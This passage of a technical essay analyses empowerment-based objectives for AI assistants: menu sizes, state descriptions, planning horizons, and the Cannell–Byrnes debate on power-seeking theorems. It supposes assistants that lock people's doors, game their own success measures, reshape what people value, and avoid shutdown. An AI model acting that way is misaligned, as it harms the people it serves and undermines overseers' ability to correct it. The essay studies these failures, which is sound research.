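An assistant that maximizes capacity would show all 100 items and look for more. One that maximizes goal-attainment power would show 19, which is clearly better, but the person would still get the wrong thing almost half the time. Other values of b give similar results. With z = 2, the menu that maximizes goal-attainment power for any fairly reliable person is one on which they succeed only slightly more than half the time, and most people would call that a bad menu. At b = 3, showing ten items instead of 19 lowers goal-attainment power by only 0.15 bits and raises the success rate to 69%. A designer who set z to 3 would get ten as the recommendation.

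The best menu size is also sensitive to b, which someone has to estimate. It is about 6 items at b = 2 and 54 at b = 4. The same person may well have a different b when tired or when the labels are clearer, so an assistant might help more by improving the labels than by shortening the list.

Duplicate actions can also lower the score. With one red and one green button and b = 3, the person scores 0.86 bits. Adding eight more green buttons reduces this to 0.55, because the model treats each of them as another chance to miss red. Channel capacity is one bit in both cases. The model is right if the buttons are scattered over a crowded panel, but not if they are in a row marked "green".

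The figure of 19 applies to a single choice, but the assistant can split a choice into stages. Suppose it sorts 100 items into ten groups of ten, and the person is as reliable at each stage as with any menu of ten. They get the intended item 48% of the time instead of 17%, and their power rises from 1.51 to 4.51 bits. Discounting for the extra step, at a factor of 0.99, removes only about 0.03 bits. The formula therefore limits how many items the assistant should show at once, but gives no reason to withhold the other 81.

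Sometimes the hardware fixes the number of options. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot has k buttons and can label each with a behaviour it must then follow when the button is pressed. If the person never errs and the robot's objective counts only their immediate power, the robot should choose the set of labels that best covers the person's possible goals. The suggested method starts with k goals picked at random and finds the best behaviour for each. It then assigns every possible goal to the behaviour that serves it best, finds a new behaviour for each group, and repeats. Like impoverished empowerment, this reduces a huge set of possibilities to a few, but it selects behaviours that each serve many goals, whereas the grid agent keeps action sequences that lead to places few other sequences reach. A household robot with four buttons would be more useful if they were chosen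 by the goals they serve, provided that its list of possible goals resembles what people in the house might want.

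## State representation: which differences count as different outcomes

Giving a person a second red button raises their empowerment only if the state description records which button they pressed. The choice of which details of the world to record can therefore change which states score highest, even when the actions, the horizon and the physics stay the same.

### A box that the agent cannot sense

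Klyubin and colleagues tested this with their box on an endless grid, at a horizon of five steps. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells from any starting cell, so every cell would score 5.93 bits. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it sensed the box's position as well as its own.

| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
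| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks the agent's movement, so cells near it score slightly lower. From the lowest-scoring cell, the agent can reach 58 cells. Sensing the fixed box makes no difference, because the agent can't move it. A pushable box never blocks the agent. If the agent senses only its own position, every cell scores the same and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. If it also senses the box, cells near the box score highest, and from the best one the agent can bring about roughly 220 combinations of its own position and the box's.

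With a two-step horizon and the box directly to its right, the agent can still reach only 13 cells. But it can return to its starting cell with the box either pushed or untouched, and it can reach the cells just above and below the box's original position either by going round the box or by pushing it first. Counting these differences in the box's position gives 16 outcomes instead of 13, or 4 bits instead of 3.70.

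Salge and colleagues stress that the agent could already move the box, and that the new sensor only lets it tell the results apart. They suggest that designers could use the choice of sensors to direct an agent, for example by giving it only a location sensor if they want it to focus on moving around. That may work well, but the designer is then choosing the behaviour through the sensor, much as Jung and colleagues chose it by giving the acrobot a "balance" action.

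When an AI assistant serves a person, its model of the world takes the place of the sensor. If the model leaves out the person's friendships, the assistant can cut the person off from their friends without lowering the person's empowerment score.

### Merging outcomes

Leaving something out of the description merges all the states that differ only in that respect. Let f be the rule that assigns each detailed state S to a broader state f(S). For any pattern of choice among the actions A,

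I(A; S) = I(A; f(S)) + I(A; S | f(S))

The last term is the information about the actions that lies in the details within each broader state, and it can't be negative. The pattern of choice that gives the highest mutual information under the broad description therefore gives at least as much under the detailed one, where another pattern may give even more. So merging outcomes can lower empowerment but never raise it.

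If no broader state contains more than m detailed ones, the last term is at most log₂ m, so merging lowers a score by between 0 and log₂ m bits. Merging can therefore reverse the ranking of two states only if their scores under the detailed description differ by less than log₂ m bits.

An agent free to choose its own description could therefore never lower its empowerment by choosing the most detailed one. Salge and colleagues describe experiments in which simulated evolution placed an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment. The experimenters had to add a small penalty for each sensor to avoid degenerate results.

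### Ten lamps and four doors

Suppose an assistant can take a person to one of two rooms. The first has ten switches, each controlling a lamp that nobody needs. The second has four doors, to a clinic, a school, a workplace and a market. Within the horizon, the person can set any pattern of lamps in the first room or go through any one door in the second.

| What the description records about the lamps | Room with lamps | Room with doors |
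|---|---|---|
| Which lamps are on | 1,024 outcomes, 10 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| How many lamps are on | 11 outcomes, 3.46 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Whether any lamp is on | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Nothing | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |

With the full state description, the assistant takes the person to the lamps, and the second room would need 1,024 doors to offer as many outcomes. If the description omits the lamps, the assistant takes the person to the doors. The assistant's preference switches somewhere between recording how many lamps are on and recording only whether any are on, and nothing about the lamps or doors makes that point special.

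The problem remains in a building where the person can set the lamps and then choose a door, which gives them 12 bits of empowerment. Locking three of the four doors removes 2 bits and installing three more lamps adds 3, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would lock the doors if that allowed it to install the lamps.

Researchers who plan with rewards have a standard test for which states they may merge. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes the classic version, bisimulation, which treats two states as one only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and gives the same chances of moving to each merged group. If rewards depend only on the places a person reaches, all the lamp patterns pass this test and become one state. Empowerment has no reward, and the test is of little use without one. A designer could pass it by merging nothing,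 or by merging the whole world into a single state, which would make everybody's empowerment zero because every action would lead to that state.

### Not knowing where one starts

Merging outcomes is easy to confuse with blurring an agent's knowledge of its starting state. Salge and colleagues give an inequality for this kind of blurring:

E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

E(R) is the average empowerment of an agent that always knows its exact state R. E(K) is the average for an agent that knows only a rough context K, such as being somewhere in the north of the map. E_free is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about its current state. Knowing less about the starting state never increases average empowerment, so E(R) ≥ E(K) ≥ E_free.

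Suppose half of all rooms with two buttons and a lamp have a fault that keeps the lamp red whichever button a person presses. The person's empowerment is 1 bit in a working room and 0 in a faulty one, which averages 0.5 bits. If they can't tell which kind of room they are in, their empowerment is the capacity of a channel in which pressing left always gives red and pressing right gives green half the time, which is 0.32 bits.

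Merging outcomes never raises any state's score, but merging the two rooms into one state can. Here the faulty room's score rises from 0 to 0.32 bits while the working room's falls from 1 to 0.32, because only the average has to go down. An assistant that can't tell whose equipment is broken would give both people the same score and see no reason to prioritize the one who has no control.

Salge and colleagues also define the simplest context K that loses no empowerment, meaning that E(K) equals E(R). This context picks out the differences between starting states that affect the agent's control, but someone must first decide which outcomes count as different. For example, if the description of outcomes includes the lamps, it matters whether a switch is broken.

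### An agent that senses its whole history

Adding detail to the state description can make every state score the same. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. With five actions and n steps, each of the 5ⁿ sequences leaves a different record, so the score is n × log₂ 5 in every state. In the 10-by-10 maze, every cell then scores 11.61 bits at five steps, instead of between 3.46 and 5.52. An agent locked in a single cell would score the same, because the record shows which walls it pushed against and in what order.

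This is another form of the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", caused by very detailed sensing instead of a very long horizon. Merging outcomes by dropping the record creates a ranking where there was none, because it lowers the worst cell's score by 8.15 bits and the best cell's by only 6.09. So a designer still has to choose a description, and can't just record everything and rely on the measure to rank the cells.

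Counting whole paths, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, is less extreme than recording every action, because a path records where the agent was but not what it tried to do. An agent locked in one cell has only one path and scores zero. Far from any walls, though, every action sequence produces a different path, so counting paths gives the same score as recording every action. A very detailed physical description of a real room would probably have a similar effect, since most of what people do leaves some trace.

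### Influence over things nobody wants

As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean and not where each particle of dust lies. They prove that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can fail people for this reason. Their example has a robot and a person who has one of four goals. The robot can either make a board of seven switches work while blocking the way to every goal, or open the way to the goals and freeze the board.

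At each of three steps, the person at the board can flip one of seven switches or do nothing, which allows 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the goals open, the person can reach one of four goals at any of the three steps or never reach one, which allows 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the person can't reach any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap between the two scores can grow without limit as the number of switches or steps rises.

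This result comes from the state description, because merging all the board's patterns into one state would reduce its score to zero. Counting only the state after three steps, instead of whole paths, would not remove it. The board would still offer 64 patterns (6 bits), while the other response would offer five outcomes, the four goals and the starting place (2.32 bits).

The same paper relates empowerment to goal-attainment power through a chain of inequalities:

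B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

G is the person's goal, which is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, and ξ is the path that the world takes from state s. The quantity I(G; ξ | s) is **goal revelation**, the amount that someone who watches the path learns about which goal the person was pursuing. I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information that the person's real behaviour carries into the path, and E(s) is closed-loop empowerment. If W is the person's goal-attainment power in bits, the floor B is

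B = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2ᵂ/N

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If e is so large that guessing at random would do as well, B is zero.

To see why the floor holds, suppose an observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the path fulfilled. The argument requires that no path fulfils two goals. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, and it is wrong at most a fraction e of the time. Fano's inequality converts this error rate into a minimum amount of information. The next inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The last one holds because empowerment is a maximum over patterns of behaviour that include the person's real one.

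If a person can attain each of four goals without fail, their empowerment must be at least 2 bits. If they succeed 90% of the time and reliable goals get no extra weight, the minimum is 1.37 bits. Being able to attain many goals guarantees high empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain any of them.

Goal revelation can give the same score to an interface that usually gives people what they want and one that never does. In another of the paper's examples, an interface gives the person the intended one of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that does not depend on the goal. The observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the interface to swap the two results and the person carries on as before, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Empowerment doesn't change either, since its definition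 does not specify which action should lead to which outcome. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed as often as before, so the swap is most serious for decisions that people make only once.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how far the measures agree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They randomly generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

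The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. Each match would occur 2% of the time by chance. The floor ranks states exactly as goal-attainment power does in these environments. Based on the paper's rank correlation of 0.58, the floor and empowerment rank about four in five pairs of states in the same order. The measures agreed less when there were more actions and outcomes.

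According to the paper, the measures are correlated but far from interchangeable. Still, empowerment was a fair guide to what people could attain in the simulation, where every outcome was something a person might want and there were no useless lamps. Much of the danger in the board example therefore seems to come from what the state description includes.

### Bits without limit

Ji and colleagues consider an agent that learns a set of skills before each state is assigned a random value. The agent then picks the skill with the best average value. For a finite number of states, they prove that the agent's expected gain is at least about 0.34 times the information, in bits, that its skills carry into the future state. This partly confirms an old hope that empowerment prepares an agent for tasks it doesn't yet know.

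The proof assumes that the values of different states are independent and that no state is more likely to matter than another. The guarantee therefore covers the room with the lamps only if the values of its 1,024 patterns are unrelated, even for patterns that differ by a single lamp. If values vary more in some respects than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation in the respect that varies least. Ji and colleagues prove that skills can carry any number of bits and still have an expected gain of exactly zero when the values vary only in respects that the skills don't affect. People who care about doors but not lamps have values of this kind.

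Even with independent values, the guarantee is a minimum and does not determine which of two states is more useful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can reliably choose between two outcomes, which gives 1 bit. In another, it can aim at any of three outcomes but hits its target only 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two, which gives 0.57 bits. The paper finds the second situation more useful on average, but it gives the three outcomes a wider spread of values than the two. With equal spreads, the first situation is slightly more useful. If the hit rate rises to 80%, the second is more useful even with equal spreads, although it still gives only 0.66 bits.

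In a continuous world, where positions can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, empowerment can be arbitrarily high even when the agent's choices barely affect value. Suppose the value of a position changes by at most one unit per metre. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can move in one step to any of a million points, all within a millimetre of the same spot, and stay there. Its empowerment is 19.7 bits, but its choice of point can't change the expected value by more than 0.002 units. Four places a kilometre apart would give it only 1.98 bits, but the choice between them could be worth hundreds of units. If the tiny region contained infinitely many reachable points, empowerment would be infinite at every discount factor above zero, so changing the horizon would not fix the problem.

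Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, point out that in a deterministic continuous world the standard definition of empowerment gives an infinite score in every state. They replace it with the logarithm of the volume of space that a robot can reach within a set time without colliding. In a simulation with 100 different maps, a drone trained with this measure as part of its reward reached its target 99% of the time, compared with 82% for a drone trained without it, but took about a second longer to get past the obstacle. Their sampling method counts only the drone's final position, not its final speed, a choice of state representation that makes sense for avoiding walls.

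Real sensors have limited resolution, which keeps empowerment scores finite, but the resolution can determine which of two machines scores higher without changing what either can do. Suppose a cart can drive anywhere on a floor of 1,000 square metres, and a fixed robot arm can put its tip anywhere within one cubic metre. At a resolution of 1 centimetre, the cart has 10 million distinguishable positions (23.3 bits) and the arm has 1 million (19.9 bits). At 1 millimetre, each has a billion. At a tenth of a millimetre, the arm leads by 3.3 bits, because finer resolution multiplies the arm's positions along three dimensions and the cart's along only two.

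### Counting goals instead of states

Designers could instead count the goals a person can attain rather than the states they can reach. Goal-attainment power does this, and if the list of goals contains only the four places, the room with the lamps offers nothing. This is an improvement because someone would have to add useless detail to a list of goals, whereas a physical description includes it by default.

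But the list also specifies which outcomes count as different. Suppose that a person can reach a clinic in one town, and either a library or a park in another. If the list contains these three goals, the first town scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits and the second scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Now replace "reach the clinic" with "see a doctor", "see a dentist" and "see a nurse", and suppose that the person can reliably attain each one. The first town now scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the second still scores 1. An assistant would therefore recommend the first town instead of the second, although neither town has changed.

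The choice between a doctor and a dentist may be a real one that the first list wrongly ignored, but the score would rise by the same amount if the new goals were three slightly different wordings that a single visit always fulfils. Splitting a goal can also lower the score, whereas splitting outcomes can never lower empowerment. If the person can't choose whom they see and gets each of the three a third of the time, the first town's score falls from 0 to −1.58 bits at the paper's recommended weight on reliability.

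The measure's axioms allow all of this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires the list of goals to cover every state, so that at least one goal is always fulfilled. A list whose only goal is that the world be in some state or other meets this requirement and gives everyone a score of zero. A list with a separate goal for every state also meets it, and restores the lamps' full 10 bits. Under another axiom, neutrality, a person's power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. This prevents a designer from openly favouring some goals, but it also means that three trivial goals count for more than two important ones.

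The paper suggests that the list could come from what large language models have learned about the world and people's goals, which would require general statistics but no data about any particular person. Such a list would probably be most detailed on the subjects people write about most, which may not be the ones where differences matter most to them. The paper also warns that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the world model could produce "convenient" but inaccurate results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximizes attainment can game the choice of goals by which it measures its success.

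Another of their results at least separates new wordings from new choices. It gives a minimum for goal revelation even when goals overlap:

I(G; ξ | s) ≥ P × log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

P is the share of interactions in which people get what they wanted, and Q is the share of the listed goals that an average interaction fulfils, intended or not. With 100 goals, a success rate of 90% and ten goals fulfilled per interaction, the minimum is 2.54 bits. Replacing each goal with three wordings that are always true together would leave P and Q, and therefore the minimum, unchanged, but would raise goal-attainment power by 1.58 bits. If people could instead choose among the three, Q would fall and the minimum would rise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the minimum to monitor a system but not to train it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that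 measurement. The minimum also doesn't distinguish a choice between two clinics from a choice between two lamps.

Weights would deal with splitting more directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions that designers could replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely a person is to have each goal. If the clinic has a weight of 1 and each of its three parts gets a weight of 1/3, the first town scores 0 bits both before and after the split. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give the clinic relative to the library. The designer also has to give the lamp patterns almost no weight, which takes the same judgement about what people want as leaving the lamps out of the description.

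## The argument that a long enough horizon removes the problem

Leaving the lamps out of the score takes a judgement about what people want. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that an AI system can mostly do without such judgements if it looks far enough ahead. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the case in roughly four steps:

1. More options help with nearly any long-term aim. Money, health, knowledge and allies are useful to someone who wants to cure a disease and to someone who wants to sail round the world.
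2. As the planning horizon grows, the best plans for different aims become more alike, until they follow a "golden path" that empowerment estimates directly.
3. An AI system that maximizes a person's long-term empowerment therefore serves their long-term aims without knowing what they are.
4. A capable AI system will need models of itself and other people anyway, so it can pursue a person's empowerment about as easily as its own.

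Cannell prefers a long-horizon empowerment objective to teaching the system people's values because errors in a model of those values would compound over time, and the values will drift. He concedes that this objective covers only the long term. For what people want now, he would add a separate learned model, which he expects to be much easier to build than a model of long-term values.

He cites an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase a leader's choices without knowing the leader's goal. A reward lay at the end of a tunnel in a maze. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the leader's path, because entering the tunnel would leave the leader with few choices. With a longer horizon, it moved out of the way. The longer horizon made the assistant less paternalistic, but presumably only because the leader could come back out. If the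 tunnel had locked behind the leader, a longer horizon would have given the assistant no reason to move.

In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned the last step. He has a concept of empowerment but no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He expects a concept that an AI system learned from everyday examples to extrapolate no better, so he would rather give the system an explicit formula. That formula would need a horizon, a list of actions and a state description, so someone would still have to make the choices that Cannell hoped to avoid.

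### What the theorems about keeping options prove

Cannell's first two steps resemble results that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that follows the best possible plan. In their main example, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down for good. The right room has two places where the agent can stay, while the left room has one, plus another that the agent must leave at once.

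If an assignment of rewards makes the left room better, swapping the left room's rewards with those of matching places in the right room makes the right room better. Every assignment that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, so the right room is better or equal in at least half of all rearrangements of the rewards. The theorems use "most" to mean at least half in this sense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result for shutdown. An agent that maximizes its average reward avoids shutdown in at least three-quarters of rearrangements, because shutdown is only one of four places where the agent can stay.

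The theorems come in two versions. One holds at every discount factor, but it requires the larger set of futures to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy. This version cannot rank the two doors from the earlier example, because door B eventually leads to more cells but door A leads to more at the next step (five against two).

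The other version compares only the places where an agent could end up. It covers many more worlds, but it applies only to an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such an agent ignores the slow walk down the corridor, and the theorem favours door B. If the rewards of the 69 cells are independent draws from the same distribution, the best cell has a 60/69 (87%) chance of being behind door B. This partly supports Cannell, because the tendency becomes more general as distant rewards gain weight.

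His inference fails in the lobby in front of the doors, where an agent that maximizes empowerment at a long horizon waits forever. An agent with a goal stays there only if the lobby is itself the best of the 70 cells, which happens one time in 70. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay. Optimal agents keep options open on the way to something else, whereas an assistant that maximized a person's options would try to keep that person in the lobby.

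Keeping more options open can also take an agent out of its way. In another of the paper's examples, one road keeps three final destinations available and another keeps only two of them. The first road gives the agent more power on average, but it is the better choice for only a third of goals and a detour for the other two-thirds.

Cannell also says that maximizing empowerment is equivalent to planning for somebody whose future values are completely uncertain. This can be checked with Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which averages the value of the best plan over all the rewards an agent might have. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no discounting, an agent that can settle in any of k places has a power of k/(k + 1). If nothing happens by chance, its empowerment is log₂ k. Both measures rise with k, so they rank starting places in the same order.

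In the wall example, an agent that maximizes expected bits of empowerment accepts any chance of permanent helplessness below 1/3, but an agent that averages over random values accepts only a chance below about 9%. The second agent can already reach 16 states with the wall standing, so it has a good chance of finding one it likes without taking the risk. Complete uncertainty about someone's values is therefore not a reason to maximize their empowerment when the plan could fail.

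These theorems describe what an agent with a goal does with its own options, and none of them concerns an assistant. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking agents disempower others, though they conjecture that agents with a discount factor near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Yang and colleagues mention the theorems when they discuss assistants that increase a user's options, but their experiments show that such an assistant can take options away from a bystander.

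### The theorems also depend on what counts as a state

The 87% figure treats each cell as one state. If the small room behind door A also contains three switches that each control a lamp, it has 9 × 8 = 72 states, compared with 60 behind door B. The theorem then favours door A, although nothing about the hall has changed. Convergence therefore depends on the state description, just as empowerment does.

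Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the shutdown result. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might stand for counting a different number of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will enter it. Anyone who accepts this has an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, but replying that a sophisticated agent would treat all the dream states alike means giving up the method of counting states.

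Thorstad also argues that results about rearranged values reveal little about any actual agent. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not close to having the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad is criticizing the argument that AI systems will seek power over humanity, but the point applies equally to Cannell's more hopeful use of convergence. Most rearrangements of a person's values would make them value some pattern of lamps more than all their friends. Cannell limits his claim to "reasonable" utility functions, but deciding which ones are reasonable requires some of the knowledge about values that he wanted to do without.

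The fact that something would be useful to a person also doesn't mean the person wants it. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An assistant that maximized his options would have no reason to avoid the robbery unless its objective included the bank's other customers.

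### Shared plans and saturated scores

The corridor behind door B contains a small golden path. Suppose an agent at the closed end wants to reach one of the 60 cells, each equally likely to be its goal. For 55 of them, the best plan begins with the same five steps into the hall, and the plans diverge after that. They share those five steps because the corridor has only one exit, and a longer horizon would not lengthen the shared part.

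At a horizon of ten steps, empowerment rises along this shared route, from 5.32 bits at the closed end of the corridor to 5.91 in the first cell of the hall. Once the scores saturate, at 14 steps, empowerment gives the agent no reason to leave the corridor, even though most goals still require the agent to do so.

Turner and colleagues' measure of power has the same limit. They prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

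Cannell is probably thinking of a world richer than a corridor, where options compound. Someone who invests early or learns to read has more to build on later, so a delay can still matter at a very long horizon. Turner and colleagues point to a parallel in economics called turnpike theory, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be best. Plans with different final targets can follow the same path of fast growth for most of their length, much as drivers with different destinations use the same motorway. Cannell's second step is most plausible in this setting. But each plan must eventually leave the shared path to reach its target, and a measure of options alone gives no reason to leave it.

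Cannell adds that convergence is fast by human standards. An adult life of 32 years contains about 10¹¹ of the brain's fastest cycles, far more than the number of steps in experiments where approximate empowerment is already useful. But this compares steps of very different lengths. A move in a grid world may stand for a muscle twitch or a change of career, so we can't tell from the number of moves how many years people's plans would take to converge.

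### The lander that would not land

One reader of the essay raised the lunar-lander experiment, in which Du and colleagues' copilot hovered instead of landing when empowerment had too much weight. Cannell replied that the game is far too short to test convergence, and that hovering maximizes only short-term empowerment. If the craft had limited fuel, and the pilot could live and work for years after a safe landing, landing would be the best plan for empowerment.

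Cannell is right that a longer horizon would lower the score for hovering by including the crash, but it is less clear that it would make the copilot land promptly. Suppose the craft has fuel for 100 steps and needs ten of them to land. Landing at step 90 avoids the crash just as landing at once does, and until then the pilot can still choose among all the landing sites within reach. Unless an early landing brings some other advantage, hovering for 90 steps scores higher. If options on the ground kept compounding over years of work, the delay would lose the pilot many of them, but in a world like the open grid, the loss would shrink as the horizon grew. Du and colleagues did not report a test with different horizons, so Cannell's prediction remains untested.

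### Protecting people from their mistakes

Another reader objected that people sensibly take options away when they put up fences by stairs, restrict dangerous drugs and design sockets that cover live wires. Cannell answered that these precautions raise long-term empowerment, because death, disability and addiction remove far more options than a fence does. The reader replied that a perfectly rational person would not fall down the stairs, so the fence helps only if the measure of empowerment accounts for human irrationality, and that modelling this irrationality is much of the original problem.

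A stair gate can lower or raise a child's empowerment, depending on why the child falls. Suppose a child can go to any of eight places in a house or fall down the stairs. If the child falls only by choosing to go that way, there are nine outcomes (3.17 bits), and a gate reduces them to eight (3 bits). The gate lowers the score because channel capacity counts a bad choice as one more option. Now suppose the child also stumbles down the stairs 5% of the time, whatever they try to do. The score without the gate is then about 2.91 bits, so the gate raises it, because channel capacity counts a stumble as a loss of control.

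Cannell answers that the AI system should use its own, better model of the world instead of the child's, and put up the gate if it predicts a fall. But to predict that the child will choose to walk off the top step, the system must model the child's mistakes. Cannell comes close to accepting this elsewhere in his essay, where he points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and that channel capacity counts this money as already theirs. He suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach.

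Turner and colleagues give an example in which this correction changes the recommendation. One branch of a fork leads to two places that are easy to find, and the other leads to one that is easy to find and two that the agent can reach only by picking exactly the right action from an enormous list. With random rewards, the second branch gives a perfect planner more power than the first (3/4 against 2/3) but gives less to an agent that will never find the hidden places (1/2 against 2/3). They therefore define a version of power that uses the best plan an agent knows about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* goes further, since its model of human behaviour can also include what people know about the AI system and what they expect others to do. An assistant can more easily avoid learning what people want than how they choose.

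### Spending options

People also give up options on purpose, as when tourists shut themselves in submarines or protesters tie themselves to trees. Cannell thinks that most such cases convert one kind of option into another. An evening out turns money into friendships, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a story to tell. He accepts that some cases simply use up options, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, and that an AI system optimizing only for empowerment would always oppose them.

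A longer horizon does not help here. If the number of things a person can do is proportional to their savings, spending 1% of the savings lowers their empowerment by log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits. If savings grow at the same rate whatever their size, the loss is still 0.0145 bits after ten years or a hundred. Cannell mentions that designers could lower the discount factor to match human impatience, but he warns that lowering it too far would undo the convergence of different aims. A discount factor high enough to make those aims converge therefore gives less weight to enjoying anything now than a lower one would.

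The hardest case is a person who wants to die. Cannell sees it as an advantage of empowerment that the system would try to prevent suicide, because nearly everyone would rather end their suffering than their life if they could. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. The measure cannot distinguish a passing crisis from a settled decision at the end of a terminal illness, because death scores zero in both.

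Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) makes a general objection about spending options. People with options now can choose to have fewer later, so a system that always maximizes their later options would never leave them free to use any now, and the same would be true at every later date. Cannell replied that a system could maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, and its objective would then not depend on how they spent it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this removes the specific problem. But the system would still oppose all pure spending until 2048, and someone would have to choose the date. Cannell's more general version uses a continuous schedule with a learned discount rate, which depends on knowing how people weigh the present against the future.

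### Fun and friendship for their own sake

Byrnes's deeper worry is that the system would change what people want. People value beauty, friendship and fun for their own sake, and value power largely as a means to them. A system that optimizes only for people's power has an incentive to make them value only power. For example, it might replace trust between friends with automatically enforced contracts that coordinate people better, and remove the feelings that no longer serve a purpose.

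Empowerment measured at a single moment gives the system no reason to change what a person wants, because channel capacity does not depend on the person's wants. The system gains a reason when it adds up scores over time or aims for a high score at a later date, since someone who wants only power will reach higher-scoring states than someone who uses it to take holidays. A longer planning horizon gives that difference more time to grow.

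Cannell replies that an advanced AI system could create wealth for people more effectively than it could turn them into better creators of wealth. He adds that it would need a conservative definition of the people it serves, or it could satisfy its objective by turning them into copies of itself. He also thinks much of what people enjoy, such as curiosity, status and most video games, comes from the drive for empowerment, and that the values that differ most from that drive are the most likely to drift anyway. Byrnes answers that those are the values that decide whether the future is worth having, and that under a strong optimizer, power will no longer bring the things that usually accompany it. The conservative definition might prevent this, but only by specifying which human traits to keep.

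Cannell's separate model of short-term wants would then have to cover everything that people value for its own sake. A designer would have to decide how many bits of empowerment a good meal is worth. Byrnes suspects that a good enough model of what people want would make the empowerment term unnecessary, because a system that cared about human flourishing would give people options as a means to it. Friendship is also a long-term want. People hope to keep their friends for fifty years, and Byrnes wants friendship itself to survive into the distant future. A model that covered friendship would have to include some of the long-term values that Cannell's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

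## Can the right scale be derived from a principle?

Cannell hoped that a long enough horizon would spare designers most judgements about what people value. A general rule that derives the horizon or the state description from the structure of the world might do the same. It would also stop designers from adjusting the look-ahead until the system behaves as they want, as Jung and colleagues did for their control problems.

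### The horizon at which scores differ most

Anthony and colleagues thought each world has a suitable horizon, long enough to include distant features but too short for the scores to saturate. One way to find it would be to choose the horizon at which the scores differ most.

One example is a maze of 13 cells, with a 3-by-3 room and a four-cell corridor that opens into the middle of one side of the room. The room cell next to the corridor is the entrance. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put.

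| Horizon | Gap between best and worst cell | Standard deviation of scores | Pairs of cells with different scores (of 78) | Highest-scoring cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.32 bits | 0.35 bits | 53 | Centre of the room and entrance |
| 2 steps | 1.74 bits | 0.44 bits | 62 | Centre of the room |
| 3 steps | 1.58 bits | 0.45 bits | 64 | Entrance |
| 4 steps | 1.38 bits | 0.35 bits | 67 | Entrance and nearest corridor cell |
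| 5 steps | 0.70 bits | 0.19 bits | 57 | Six cells tie |
| 6 steps | 0.24 bits | 0.07 bits | 32 | Ten cells tie |
| 7 steps | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | All cells tie |

The rule narrows the choice to the middle range but doesn't determine a single horizon. The gap between the best and worst cells is largest at two steps, the standard deviation at three, and the number of pairs with different scores at four. All three measures are reasonable readings of "differ most", but the choice among them affects where the agent goes. With a horizon of two steps it goes to the centre of the room, and with three it goes to the entrance.

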